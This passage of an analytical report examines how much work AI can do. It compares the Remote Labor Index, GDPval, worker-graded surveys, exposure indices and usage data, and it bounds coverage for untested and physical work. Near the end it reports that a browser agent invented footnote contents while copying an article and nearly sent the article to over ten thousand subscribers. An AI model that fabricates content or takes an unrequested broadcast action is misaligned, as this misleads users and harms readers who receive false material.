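| Four earlier agents, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge passed nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did, and more than twice as much of Opus 4.8's. But it ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

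A judge can be good at ranking work but bad at counting how much of it is good enough. Suppose a head chef has to judge her trainees' dishes from photographs. She compares some photographs with the actual dishes and works out how good a dish has to look before she can send it out. Then a new group of trainees arrives who cook slightly better than the old group but are much better at arranging food on a plate. She will correctly rank the new group higher, but she will also send out a lot of undercooked dishes, because her rule depended on a link between looks and cooking that no longer holds.

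Something similar probably happened with the automated judge. For a project that included redesigning a bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. To spot this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it. Current agents are bad at using such programs, so the AI judge has some of the same weaknesses as the agents it judges.

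The Center concludes that an automated judge is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people for measuring absolute capability. Even when it ranks agents correctly, its scores can misstate how much they improved. Between the four earlier agents and GPT-5.5, the pass rate roughly doubled when people judged the work but rose about sixfold when the automated judge did, so the automated scores greatly overstated the rate of improvement.

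GDPval also has an automated grader, whose grades match those of human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than the experts' grades match each other. The overall score could still be wrong if the grader's mistakes mostly favour the AI, because they would add up, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out. OpenAI doesn't use the grader as a replacement for human experts.

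The same caution applies to GDPval-AA, a version of the test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The company has used an AI judge for this version. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a 2026 newsletter article, reports that Claude Opus 5 had a rating of 1861, over 100 points above Fable 5. These are Elo ratings, like those used in chess, and on the usual scale a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of direct comparisons. So Opus 5 probably produces better work than Fable 5 on these tasks, but we can't tell from its rating what share of them it does as well as a professional.

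### Why the two scores are so far apart

The gap already existed in 2025, when GPT-5 scored 39.0% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. It probably isn't explained by GDPval grading on preference and the Remote Labor Index on acceptability. Being preferred would be easier than being accepted if the competing work were poor, but GDPval compares models with experienced professionals, whose work is usually good. A usable but slightly weaker report loses on GDPval, though it might pass on the Remote Labor Index. If GDPval's graders had judged whether the work was acceptable, GPT-5's score would probably have risen to around 80%, widening the gap.

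The two tests differ far more in the kinds of work they include. GDPval has many reports, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index has many animations, 3D models and architectural drawings, which agents have to check by looking at them and moving around in them. Many of the failures when the Index launched happened because agents couldn't tell that their work was wrong. The few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, writing, data retrieval and simple web graphics, which suggests that agents did best on projects where they could avoid complicated visual software.

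GDPval's results also suggest that models have trouble with visual work. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its deliverables carefully, including by converting them to images and looking at them. The share of attempts in which it looked at images of its work rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. But 64% of its PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors, down from 86%.

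The two tests also leave out different kinds of work, which affects their scores in opposite ways. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of the projects, so including them would reveal little. They left out back-end programming and desktop applications because judges couldn't easily inspect them in a web browser. AI is relatively good at writing and coding, so both choices probably lower the score. If they had added 60 writing projects and Fable 5 had passed 80% of them, its score would have been 29% instead of 16%. GDPval, by contrast, leaves out tasks that need specialised commercial software, a lot of unwritten knowledge, or communication with other people. Many of those are probably hard for AI, so leaving them out raises the score.

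The context supplied with each task may also explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to account for a gap this large unless the Remote Labor Index's briefs are much vaguer than GDPval's requests. GDPval's requests often specify where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what the result should look like. GPT-5 did worse when these requests were cut to 42% of their original length, mainly because it struggled to work out what it needed to know. But the Remote Labor Index also supplies a brief and files, which its creators checked were sufficient for the work.

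The Remote Labor Index's projects are also longer than GDPval's tasks, with a median of 11.5 hours against four. But length alone probably doesn't explain the difference in results. GPT-5 and the other models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, while agents on the Remote Labor Index did no worse on the projects that took people longest (discussed in a later section).

Mazeika and colleagues think that GDPval mostly contains tasks many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, and that a high score shows AI can help with a job even if it can't finish a whole project. The second claim seems right. A lawyer who gets a good first draft from an AI system has saved time, but she still has to run the case. The first claim is a little unfair, because GDPval also includes engineering designs and video editing, although those are a small part of it.

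The Remote Labor Index is more useful for judging coverage because it measures the share of a stated set of projects that met a stated standard. A reasonable estimate is that in mid-2026 the best agent could do between 11% and 20% of this kind of freelance project unaided. That range doesn't extend to accounting or law. GDPval instead supports the claim that AI often produces work as good as a professional's on well-specified office tasks. Having the same judges score both sets of tasks for acceptability would show how much of the gap between the two results comes from the work itself.

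Another competent freelancer might not score 100% on either scale, because they would sometimes produce something worse than the original and the judges would fail it. If freelancers passed only 68% of the time, like the human-written code in METR's second comparison, Fable 5's score would be about 23% of the human level rather than 16%. The 68% is only an illustration, since design work may be nothing like code review. A measured human score would make the AI scores much easier to interpret.

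### Work that neither test includes

Neither test includes physical work. GDPval includes nurses, but only for tasks like writing a care plan, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out even photography, because a photographer has to be there in person.

Both tests also leave out most work with other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, which requires a conversation with the client, and project management, which requires a team. GDPval covers customer service representatives and sales managers, but its tasks don't include live exchanges with customers or staff. A model that writes excellent replies to complaints might still handle an angry caller badly.

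In both tests, somebody else has already decided what needs doing. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding whether a legal brief is the right approach. The client may also change his mind after seeing a draft. A system that gets one set of instructions and submits one deliverable faces neither problem.

The Remote Labor Index also excludes work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation, where a client may wait months to see whether a website has risen in the rankings. It leaves out open-ended jobs too, like keeping a company's books from year to year. An accountant who makes a mistake in March may have to find and correct it in December, and a test that ends when she hands over a spreadsheet can't measure whether she does.

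Even within its 44 occupations, GDPval tests only part of the work. The 220 tasks that experts graded involve 208 O\*NET tasks. O\*NET lists about 20 tasks per occupation, or nearly 900 for the 44 occupations, so the graded set involves roughly a quarter of them, often with a single example. It involves about 1% of O\*NET's tasks for all occupations.

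## Estimates across all occupations

GDPval covers so little of O\*NET partly because professionals have to spend time on every task and every comparison. Researchers who want to cover every occupation need methods that take less of that time. Some ask workers to grade short written answers from AI systems. Others estimate how much time AI could save on each task, or count the tasks that people already bring to a chatbot. Only the workers' grades show whether AI's work was good enough to use, and they apply to a narrower kind of work than readers might assume from the headline figure.

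### Workers grading AI answers

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech report what they believe is the broadest test so far of AI on realistic work. They collected over 60,000 grades for answers that 41 language models gave to examples of 6,648 O\*NET tasks.

The study began with 18,786 tasks from a slightly older edition of O\*NET. OpenAI's GPT-4 estimated from each task's description whether a language model could save a worker at least 10% of the time it takes. This left 11,768 tasks, or 63%. For nearly all of these, a newer model, GPT-5, wrote scenarios of about 150 words that contained all the information needed for an answer. A scenario for a hotel manager, for example, might describe a guest's complaint and the hotel's refund policy and call for a reply. GPT-5 also checked that each scenario represented a meaningful part of the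 O\*NET task and needed only a written answer. For each scenario in the survey, five of the 41 models then wrote an answer, with instructions to use no more than 700 words.

The graders were US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each grader first confirmed that the scenario was realistic and typical of the task, then graded the five answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them. Nobody told the graders that AI had written the answers. The researchers replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, repetitive grades, implausible time estimates and similar problems.

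The table shows the results for all 41 models together. The shares for single grades are differences between the published totals.

| Grade | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Usable without edits, better than an average worker's | 27.0% |
| 8 | Usable without edits, about as good as an average worker's | 22.7% |
| 7 | Usable without edits, but only just good enough | 10.3% |
| 1–6 | Needs edits or has to be redone | 40.0% |

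Sixty percent of the answers were usable without editing, and 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's. Answers graded 4 to 6 were useful after editing, and at most about a tenth scored below 4. Counting these edited answers as successes too would therefore raise the success rate to 90% or more. The success rate calculated from the same grades can be 27%, 50%, 60% or 90%, depending on the standard for success.

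The standard matters just as much for newer models. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 615 questions from business-school cases. An AI judge marked each answer against a checklist based on the instructor's solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% with partial credit but satisfied the whole checklist on only 49.6% of the questions. Partial credit is probably fairer for a strategy essay, which can leave things out and still be good, but the stricter score would be a better guide for a tax return.

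In the MIT survey, the share of usable answers ranged from 49.8% for legal occupations to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. Computer and mathematical occupations scored 55.6%, below the 66.8% for cleaning and groundskeeping. The survey included only the parts of a cleaner's work that can be done in writing, such as planning a rota, and these may be easier than the written parts of a programmer's work. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that AI is better at cleaning buildings than at programming. Lawyers may also grade more harshly than mechanics. The legal figure comes from only 600 grades of answers to about 120 scenarios, so its sampling error is at least four percentage points either way.

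The models in the survey came out between June 2023 and August 2025, and many were small or already outdated when the workers graded their answers. Mertens and colleagues estimate that, for models that were among the best at release, the success rate on tasks that take a person 90 minutes rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The best models of December 2026 would probably do better, but how much better depends on the rate of improvement, which later sections discuss.

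### Why 60% is not a share of all work

The 60% applies only to tasks that passed GPT-4's filter. If AI could do none of the tasks that GPT-4 rejected, and the 6,648 tasks in the survey were typical of those it kept, the share of all O\*NET tasks would be

0.626 × 0.60 = 0.376, or about 38%.

At average-worker quality, the same calculation gives 31%.

Even the 38% figure assumes that a model which answers the scenario has done the task. For most of the tasks it hasn't, because many tasks that only partly consist of writing passed GPT-4's 10% threshold. For example, a scenario based on the task of inspecting and repairing boilers might ask for an inspection plan. A model might write one that any technician would accept, but someone would still have to inspect and repair the boiler. The 38% is therefore closer to the share of O\*NET tasks for which AI could produce some useful writing. It also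 counts every task equally, so it isn't a share of hours or wages.

The scenarios also gave the models all the facts they needed. In a real job, finding those facts may take longer than writing the answer. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the models didn't have to open files, use a company's software or ask anybody a question. These limits probably explain much of the contrast with the Remote Labor Index, where agents had to deliver finished files and the best one passed fewer than a sixth of the projects.

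The grading may have made the models look better than they were, for two reasons. Graders had no human-written answer for comparison, so they compared each answer with their own idea of an average worker. They also only had to read the answer, so they could have missed problems that appear only in use, such as a safety procedure that reads well but fails when someone follows it.

Graders' time estimates are another reason for caution. Graders estimated that the typical scenario would take a person 2.75 hours, which is a lot for an answer of under 700 words. Some graders may have been thinking of the whole O\*NET task, in which case the models did less work than the estimates suggest.

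The 38% estimate relies on GPT-4's judgments of which tasks language models could help with, made when GPT-4 was OpenAI's most advanced model. Newer systems can probably help with some of the tasks it excluded, which would make 38% too low. But this is unlikely to outweigh the effect of the many tasks that were only partly tested.

### Simulated workers

The filter was a simple exposure estimate, since GPT-4 judged from a description whether AI could save time. More elaborate exposure estimates are made in much the same way, but researchers report the judgments as the result instead of using them to choose what to test.

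Usually a model gets a list of things AI can do and rates each O\*NET task against it. Wan and colleagues, who published EconEvals, a set of economic tests and estimates from Stanford, in July 2026, object that this gives a score without showing how the model reached it. Their alternative is a simulated interview, in which a language model plays a worker talking to a labour economist. The model does the following:

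1. It invents a job title, an employer and a number of years of experience.
2. It describes the task in more detail and breaks it into steps, with the time each step takes.
3. It looks at a made-up request to a chatbot about the task and at a language model's response.
4. It goes back through the steps and estimates how many minutes a chatbot with those abilities would save on each.

In one example, a simulated programmer saves 25 of the 45 minutes she spends outlining an algorithm, but only 10 of the 45 minutes she spends reading the existing code. Wan and colleagues remove steps that don't belong to the task, run each simulation three times and take the median saving.

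In the simulation, AI could save substantial time, meaning at least 25%, on at least half the tasks in 46.6% of occupations. Rating the same tasks against a list of abilities gave 68.7%. The difference comes from details that a list leaves out. For restaurant hosts who take reservations, the list-based estimate was that AI could save 80–100% of the time. The simulation's estimate was at most 25%, partly because a chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's systems can't update the waiting list or call customers back.

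EconEvals compares 857 occupations, which Wan and colleagues give as 93% of those in O\*NET. But 46.6% is a share of occupations, and an occupation can qualify without AI doing much of its work. If all its tasks take equally long, an occupation qualifies when AI saves a quarter of the time on exactly half of them, which saves workers one eighth of their time overall. An occupation where AI saved 90% of the time on 49% of the tasks would not qualify.

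In the underlying data, which are easier to interpret, AI could save at least 25% of the time on 7,159 tasks, or about 38% of O\*NET's total. This matches the rough figure calculated from the MIT survey, but the match doesn't support either figure because they measure different things. The survey required the model's answer to be usable without edits, while the simulation counts a task even if a worker still does three quarters of it herself.

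The simulation uses a language model instead of real workers to estimate what the job involves, how long each step takes and how much of that time AI would save. If the model tends to leave out the time people spend checking a chatbot's answers, its estimates of the time saved will be too high in every occupation, and averaging over hundreds of occupations won't correct the error. Examining a real response is better than assuming that a chatbot has every ability on a list, but the model that evaluates the response may miss errors that a worker would catch.

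The estimates could also be too low for current systems, because the simulated worker has a chatbot rather than an agent. Wan and colleagues found that when AI saved little time on a task, the most common reason was that the work was physical. Other important reasons were privacy rules and software that only the employer can access. An employer could remove some of these obstacles by connecting an AI system to its own records, which would raise exposure even if the model hadn't improved.

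Wan and colleagues report that EconEvals also includes 226 sets of 50 benchmark questions. An AI judge compares each model's answer with one from o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. Writing enough questions to cover GDPval's occupations cost less than $1,000, compared with an estimated $500,000 or more for GDPval's own. The scores have an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval's, which makes the benchmarks a cheap way to compare models. But a model could beat o3-mini on every question without producing anything an employer would accept, so these scores don't measure coverage either.

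### How an index's design changes its total

An exposure index's total can depend heavily on how much credit it gives tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software. Mouchel and colleagues varied this credit in both the 2023 ratings and their own index, counting workers as exposed if their occupation scored above 0.5.

| Credit for tasks that need extra software or image recognition | US workers exposed, 2023 ratings | US workers exposed, newer index adjusted to Claude use |
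|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million (4%) | 8.6 million (7%) |
| Half | 36.2 million (28%) | 30.1 million (23%) |
| Full | 74.1 million (57%) | 45.0 million (34%) |

AI and the ratings are the same in every row. The newer index varies less because the models behind it put 12% to 24% of tasks in the category that depends on the credit, compared with 41% in the 2023 ratings.

Estimates also depend on what information the raters have about the job. Mouchel and colleagues had seven AI models rate the tasks twice, once with added news and research about AI, facts about working conditions, and instructions to break each task into parts. The additions lowered the number of exposed workers from 69.0 million to 39.0 million, before any adjustment for use of Claude. Compared with the 2023 ratings, the adjusted index lowers scores most for jobs that involve physical work or reacting to people in real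 time. Court reporters, for example, score 0.21, down from 0.96.

In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) assessed skills instead of tasks and weighted them by wages. They catalogued over 13,000 AI tools and matched them to more than 32,000 skills. They counted a skill as automatable if language models can use tools to perform tasks that need it. By this measure, the skills in technology occupations that overlap with AI are worth 2.2% of US wages, or about $211 billion. In administrative, financial and professional work, the overlapping skills are worth 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion.

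The 11.7% figure is a share of wages, while EconEvals' 46.6% is a share of occupations above a threshold, so the fourfold gap between them doesn't show that the two groups disagree about AI. Suppose a country has 100 occupations and AI could save time on 51% of the tasks in each. All 100 would pass a 50% threshold. If the figure were 49%, none would pass, although the amount of exposed work would be almost the same.

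The Iceberg Index could be too high or too low. Chopra and colleagues assume that a skill AI has shown in one setting carries over to others, which they say gives an upper bound. But they count only tools that businesses can already deploy, not everything the newest models can do, so they also call their estimates conservative. They leave out robots.

Chopra and colleagues checked the index in two ways, though neither shows that the tools can do the work. They found that workers often move between occupations with similar skills. They also ranked US states by exposure in technology jobs and by actual use of Claude, and 69% of the states fell into the same third of both rankings. About a third would have matched by chance, so the index seems to track where people use AI.

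### What people already use AI for

Anthropic has usage data that outside researchers lack. For its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) uses a privacy-preserving method to analyse conversations on its website and requests that other companies' software sends to its models, and matches them to O\*NET tasks. Wan and colleagues calculate that the January 2026 edition reports use for 17.2% of tasks. The index includes a task only if it has at least 15 conversations or five different accounts.

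A higher threshold gives a lower figure. Wan and colleagues also counted tasks that made up at least 0.0025% of work conversations with Claude and found 2,017, about 11% of O\*NET's total. Mouchel and colleagues report that 7.6% of tasks count as used under another of Anthropic's measures, which requires at least 100 observations. That measure also excludes any task scored below one half in the 2023 ratings, however often people use Claude for it, so it depends partly on the kind of estimate it is meant to check.

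All of these figures are far below the exposure estimates. According to the 2023 ratings, language models could speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones. Anthropic noted this in March 2026 when it compared those ratings with actual use. Of the 7,159 tasks on which Wan and colleagues think AI could save substantial time, 79.4% had little or no Claude use.

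Some of the gap probably exists because people don't use everything AI can do. Workers may not know that AI can help, or their employer may forbid them to enter confidential data. Companies also often take years to reorganise work around a new technology. Anthropic's newer edition of the index, published in June 2026, includes the first results of a user survey. Respondents said that AI could do more of their work than Claude use in their occupation suggests. However, Claude users may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, and nobody checked their answers against a test.

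Other parts of the gap come from what Anthropic's data covers, not from what AI can do. A lawyer who uses a specialised legal product, or an office worker who uses ChatGPT, doesn't appear in the data. A task that only a few hundred people do once a year may never reach 15 conversations. Use of Claude also remains concentrated in certain tasks, mostly related to coding, so its users are a poor sample of the workforce.

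Usage data can also overstate what AI can do. If an accountant asks Claude how to treat a lease, gets a wrong answer and works it out herself, her conversation still counts as use for an accounting task. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* that people may be experimenting, getting help with part of a task or supervising the model closely. Of the 1,288 tasks with some Claude use in the data Mouchel and colleagues matched, their adjusted index rated 304 (24%) as having no meaningful exposure. Most of these tasks involved some drafting or documentation, but workers spent most of their time on something AI couldn't speed up.

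For this reason, a usage figure can be higher or lower than coverage. Imagine 100 tasks, of which AI can do 10 properly. People use it for 20, including those 10, and get poor results on the other 10. Use is then 20% and coverage is 10%. If AI could do 60 of the tasks and people used it for the same 20, use would still be 20%, but coverage would be 60%.

Anthropic tried to allow for this in its January 2026 report by weighting the tasks in each occupation according to how often Claude succeeded at them and how important they were to the job. Data entry keyers and database architects were among the occupations in which Claude could do a large part of the work. This measure is much closer to coverage than a count of conversations, but people choose what to ask Claude. If they mostly bring it tasks they expect it to do well, its success rate will be higher than on a random sample of their work.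 The June edition also labels what each conversation produced, which should help separate a finished document from advice, for example, but the labels don't show whether the document was any good.

Somerstep and colleagues built a similar index from public data so others could check it. They used conversations from people who had been given free access to ChatGPT models, including some as old as GPT-3.5. Only 0.4% of occupations had AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4% in an early version of Anthropic's index. The tenfold difference could come from the users, the models, the way the researchers matched conversations to tasks, or the number of conversations they required.

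Because how much people use AI doesn't show what it can do, Somerstep and colleagues also tested an agent on almost 5,000 invented workplace scenarios in nine occupations. The agent correctly carried out about 60% of the required steps with software tools. But the model behind it, Kimi K2.5, also wrote the scenarios and simulated the tools, and another AI graded the results. If Kimi K2.5 misunderstands how an office works, the same mistake could appear in both the scenarios and the agent's responses.

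### The figures side by side

The table gives one figure from each measure. The last column shows whether that figure is a measure of task coverage.

| Measure | What is counted | Standard | Date of the AI systems | Figure | Does it measure coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT survey (Mertens and colleagues) | Answers to written examples of tasks that passed GPT-4's filter | A worker in the occupation judges the answer usable without edits | June 2023 to August 2025 | 60% | Yes, but only for short written work |
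| EconEvals (Wan and colleagues) | Occupations with substantial time savings on at least half their tasks | A language model estimates that a chatbot saves at least 25% of the time | Chatbots of about 2025–26 | 46.6% | No |
| 2023 ratings, recalculated by Mouchel and colleagues | US workers in occupations that score above 0.5 | GPT-4 judges that AI could at least halve the time | 2023 | 4% to 57% | No |
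| Iceberg Index (Chopra and colleagues) | Wage value of skills in administrative, financial and professional work | Suitable AI tools exist | 2025 | 11.7% | No |
| Economic Index (Anthropic) | O\*NET tasks with enough Claude use to report | None | Claude models in use before the January 2026 edition | 17.2% | No |
| Open Source Economic Index (Somerstep and colleagues) | Occupations with AI use in at least 75% of their tasks | None | ChatGPT models from GPT-3.5 to o3-mini | 0.4% | No |

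## Allowing for work that has not been tested

A test's coverage figure applies only to the kind of work in the test, so the judge has to decide what to assume about other work. Testers mostly choose tasks that are cheap to run, self-contained and easy to score. It would be reasonable to assume that AI does equally well on untested work if they instead drew tasks at random from everything people are paid to do.

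### Why some work gets tested

*If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* points out that someone who answers customers' questions at a software company also has to learn about new bugs as they appear and decide when to ask a colleague for help. A tester can easily collect a hundred old questions with known answers. To test the rest of the job, she would have to simulate months of new bugs and a set of busy colleagues, then find a way to score whether the AI agent interrupted them at the right moments.

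*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a test of tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In all three, the agent works from one fixed set of instructions and doesn't need to know the company's policies or strategy. The test makers also removed private information from the files, which may have made the files simpler. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that professionals will delegate and check more of their work, but not that AI can take over their entire jobs.

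APEX-Agents is the messiest of the three, because it adds duplicate files and half-finished projects unrelated to the task. In February 2026 the best agent scored 30% on it, compared with 74% on GDPval, although its tasks take an expert two hours on average and GDPval's take seven. The clutter may explain some of that difference. But the APEX-Agents tasks were also revised to make them harder for AI, and the two benchmarks use different marking methods, so we can't tell from the scores how much the clutter matters.

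Test makers often make tasks harder on purpose, which lowers scores. A benchmark on which every model scores 98% is no use for comparing models, so they look for tasks that AI still fails. Some routine office work may be missing from current tests because AI already does it well. If work that depends on other people or takes months is missing, the reason is more likely that it is hard to test, and many of the features that make it hard to test probably also make it hard for agents.

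### Benchmarks compared with jobs

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, which contain 72,342 tasks, with the work Americans do for a living. The researchers had GPT-5 match each task in a sample of about 10,000 to the O\*NET occupations and work activities it involved. People who checked some of the matches agreed with about nine in ten.

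The table shows three of the 23 fields of work. The counts and pay come from *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Field | Benchmark examples | US workers | Total annual pay | Examples per million workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 8,622 | 5.2 million | $564 billion | about 1,660 |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | $870 billion | about 175 |
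| Management | 676 | 11.0 million | $1,326 billion | about 60 |

Managers as a group earn more than twice as much as computer and mathematical workers, but less than a tenth as many examples cover their work.

The computer and mathematical field gets 39.7% of benchmarking effort, at least five times its share of jobs. Wang and colleagues put that share at 7.6%, while Wan and colleagues quote 3.5%. The lower figure fits better, since the field's 5.2 million workers are about 4% of the roughly 130 million workers in Mouchel and colleagues' data.

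Many of the neglected fields also depend heavily on computers. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work is digital, as is about 70% of the work in law and in architecture and engineering. They attribute the neglect to "methodological convenience", meaning that benchmark makers prefer fields where they can easily write instructions and verify the answers. According to The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, some activities, such as guiding and motivating subordinates, had no benchmark examples.

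Even a field with some examples may be poorly tested. Together, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the study's categories of occupational work, but a category counts as covered if it has a single example. Outside computing, business and office work, most of the tasks that agents attempted had six steps or fewer. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which introduces a new benchmark for digital work, divides that work into 55 areas and finds that 16 major earlier benchmarks together miss 13 of them.

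*A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, the company that makes APEX-Agents, uses a stricter rule and counts an O\*NET task as covered only if at least five benchmark questions correspond to it. The 29 benchmarks Mercor chose cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. The covered tasks include many that lawyers do but hardly any that legal secretaries or court clerks do. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

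That 90% is probably too high. Mercor left out benchmarks that the best models have already mastered, limited the number for each field, and acknowledges that any incomplete list will make coverage look lower than it is. A language model estimated the hours, and Mercor calls the results provisional. But even if the tested share were twice Mercor's estimate, 80% of working time would remain untested.

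### Three tasks from one person's job

Another way to learn about untested work is to give an agent some of it. A researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tried this with three tasks from his workplace, mostly from his own job. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), he argues that benchmarks don't predict automation well because their tasks have to be too tidy. By then, models had matched professionals on GDPval, but the economic effects of AI were still small.

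He chose tasks that mattered in his work and that he expected to be hard for AI, and he spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. An agent succeeded if its result was good enough for him to use.

The first was to rebuild the web interface for an economic model of AI automation. The model has more than 40 parameters, which visitors to the site can change to see the effect on economic growth. The researcher gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the academic paper, the existing website, and descriptions of the graphs and parameter ranges. Claude Code quickly produced a working site, but many of the site's predictions were very different from the real model's. It also lacked the original's feature for comparing two sets of assumptions.

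For the writing task, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article he had already published, about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. He supplied the survey questions, the results and links to earlier articles that showed the house style. The draft had no graphs or links to sources, left out some of the questions, and gave unsupported explanations. He then made about forty comments over two rounds of feedback, as colleagues would. Claude added graphs and links but introduced new problems, and he decided he would rather start again than fix the article.

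The last task, which looked like the easiest, was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. This takes him about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, couldn't copy the whole text at once, so it began copying block by block. After a restart it tried to read the article from screenshots, and he gave up on it. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text to Substack but left out some footnotes and invented the contents of the others. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

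| Task | Best result | His forecast for the end of 2026 | Date by which he gave a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface | Working site, wrong predictions | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but not worth fixing | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article on two sites | Main text on one site, false footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

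He finds writing an article easier than building the interface, but expects AI to take longer to learn to write articles. One reason is that software jobs are more numerous and better paid, so AI companies have more to gain from automating them. Another is that it's hard to judge whether an article is good, so developers can't easily measure whether a model is getting better at writing. If he is right, AI will also tend to improve more slowly at work that is hard to test, and the share of tested work it can do will overstate the share of other work it can do.

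The trial is good evidence that agents of early 2026 failed at some ordinary office work, and it shows how they failed. We can learn very little from it about the share of his job they could do. Even if he had picked the three tasks at random, an agent that could do half his work would fail all of them one time in eight. By the usual 95% standard, three failures are compatible with a share as high as 63%. But he actually picked tasks he expected to be difficult. He was also the only judge, knew that AI had done the work, and thought he could have got better results with more effort.

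Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index suggest that agents have improved since then. The researcher's forecasts for the end of 2026 are due this month, and giving current agents the same three tasks would be an easy way to check them.

He suggests that people in other occupations run similar trials on tasks they do regularly. A hundred workers with three tasks each would provide 300 results, enough to estimate coverage to within about six percentage points if the tasks were a random sample. The error would be somewhat larger in practice, because three tasks from the same job tend to be similar. The workers would have to choose the tasks at random from a record of their working time, since they may otherwise pick the ones that make the most interesting story.

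### Setting limits on total coverage

Without such a sample, the judge can still work out how much the untested work could change her answer. Let *T* be the share of all work that the tests represent, *c* the coverage of that tested work, and *u* the unknown coverage of the rest. Then

total coverage = *cT* + *u*(1 − *T*)

The share of untested work that AI can do, *u*, could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so total coverage lies between *cT* and *cT* + (1 − *T*).

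If the tests represent 10% of working hours, roughly what Mercor's map implies, and AI can do half of that tested work, total coverage is between 5% and 95%. A better score would shift this range but not narrow it, because its width is always 1 − *T*, the share of work that is untested. If AI could do all of the tested work, the range would be 10% to 100%.

Test results can prove that AI does most work only if the tested work it succeeds at, *cT*, is more than half of all work, and can prove that it doesn't only if the tested work it fails at, (1 − *c*)*T*, is at least half. Neither is possible while tests represent less than half of all work, so anyone who draws a firm conclusion in either direction from today's benchmarks is also assuming something about untested work.

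Such assumptions can be reasonable. If the judge has grounds to think that AI can do between 10% and 40% of the untested work, the range in the example shrinks from 5–95% to 14–41%, and she can say that AI doesn't yet do most work. But that conclusion depends almost entirely on her assumption, so she should state the assumption alongside the result. She can also divide the untested work into groups and make a separate assumption for each, which is easier to defend than a single assumption about everything from tax advice to roofing.

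### Jobs that people can do from home

The most useful division is between work that needs only a computer or a phone and work that needs someone to be there. A common estimate comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), which Dingel and Neiman wrote early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They used O\*NET's descriptions of working conditions to rule out occupations that, for example, require people to work outdoors every day or operate vehicles. They found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs account for 46% of wages.

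An AI system that did all the work in those jobs and nothing else would therefore fall four percentage points short of half, measured by wages, but the estimate isn't precise enough for that gap to mean much. Dingel and Neiman classify whole occupations, so the 46% presumably leaves out the desk work in jobs like nursing. If the system could also do 7.4% of the work in the other jobs, by wages, it would reach half (0.074 × 54% = 4%).

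Some jobs in the 46% may also include tasks that are awkward to do from home. *Supply and demand shocks in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) cites a survey of British and American workers in which the share of tasks they could do from home ranged from around 20% to 70%, depending on the occupation. On the very rough assumption that the share is 70% for all the jobs in Dingel and Neiman's 46% and 20% for all the others, people could do 43% of work from home, measured by wages. All of these estimates are close to half, but none is accurate enough to show whether the true figure is above or below it.

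Only as an illustration, the next table combines the 46% with a low and a high figure for how much of the work in those jobs AI can do. The low figure is Fable 5's 16% on the Remote Labor Index, and the high figure is GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval, which isn't strictly a coverage figure. Each column assumes that its test represents all work in jobs that people can do from home, but neither does.

| Share of work AI can do in all other jobs | Total coverage, low figure | Total coverage, high figure |
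|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 34% |
| 10% | 13% | 39% |
| 50% | 34% | 61% |
| All | 61% | 88% |

To do most work overall, AI would have to do 79% of the work in the other jobs with the low figure, or about 30% with the high figure. Some of that 30% could be paperwork, but the rest would have to be work that people do in person, much of it with their hands.

### Physical work

Jobs that people can't do entirely from home make up 63% of US employment and 54% of wages. The physical share of work is probably smaller than either figure, because many of these jobs include desk work and some require people to be present mainly to talk to each other. Physical work is still a large enough share to determine whether AI does most work.

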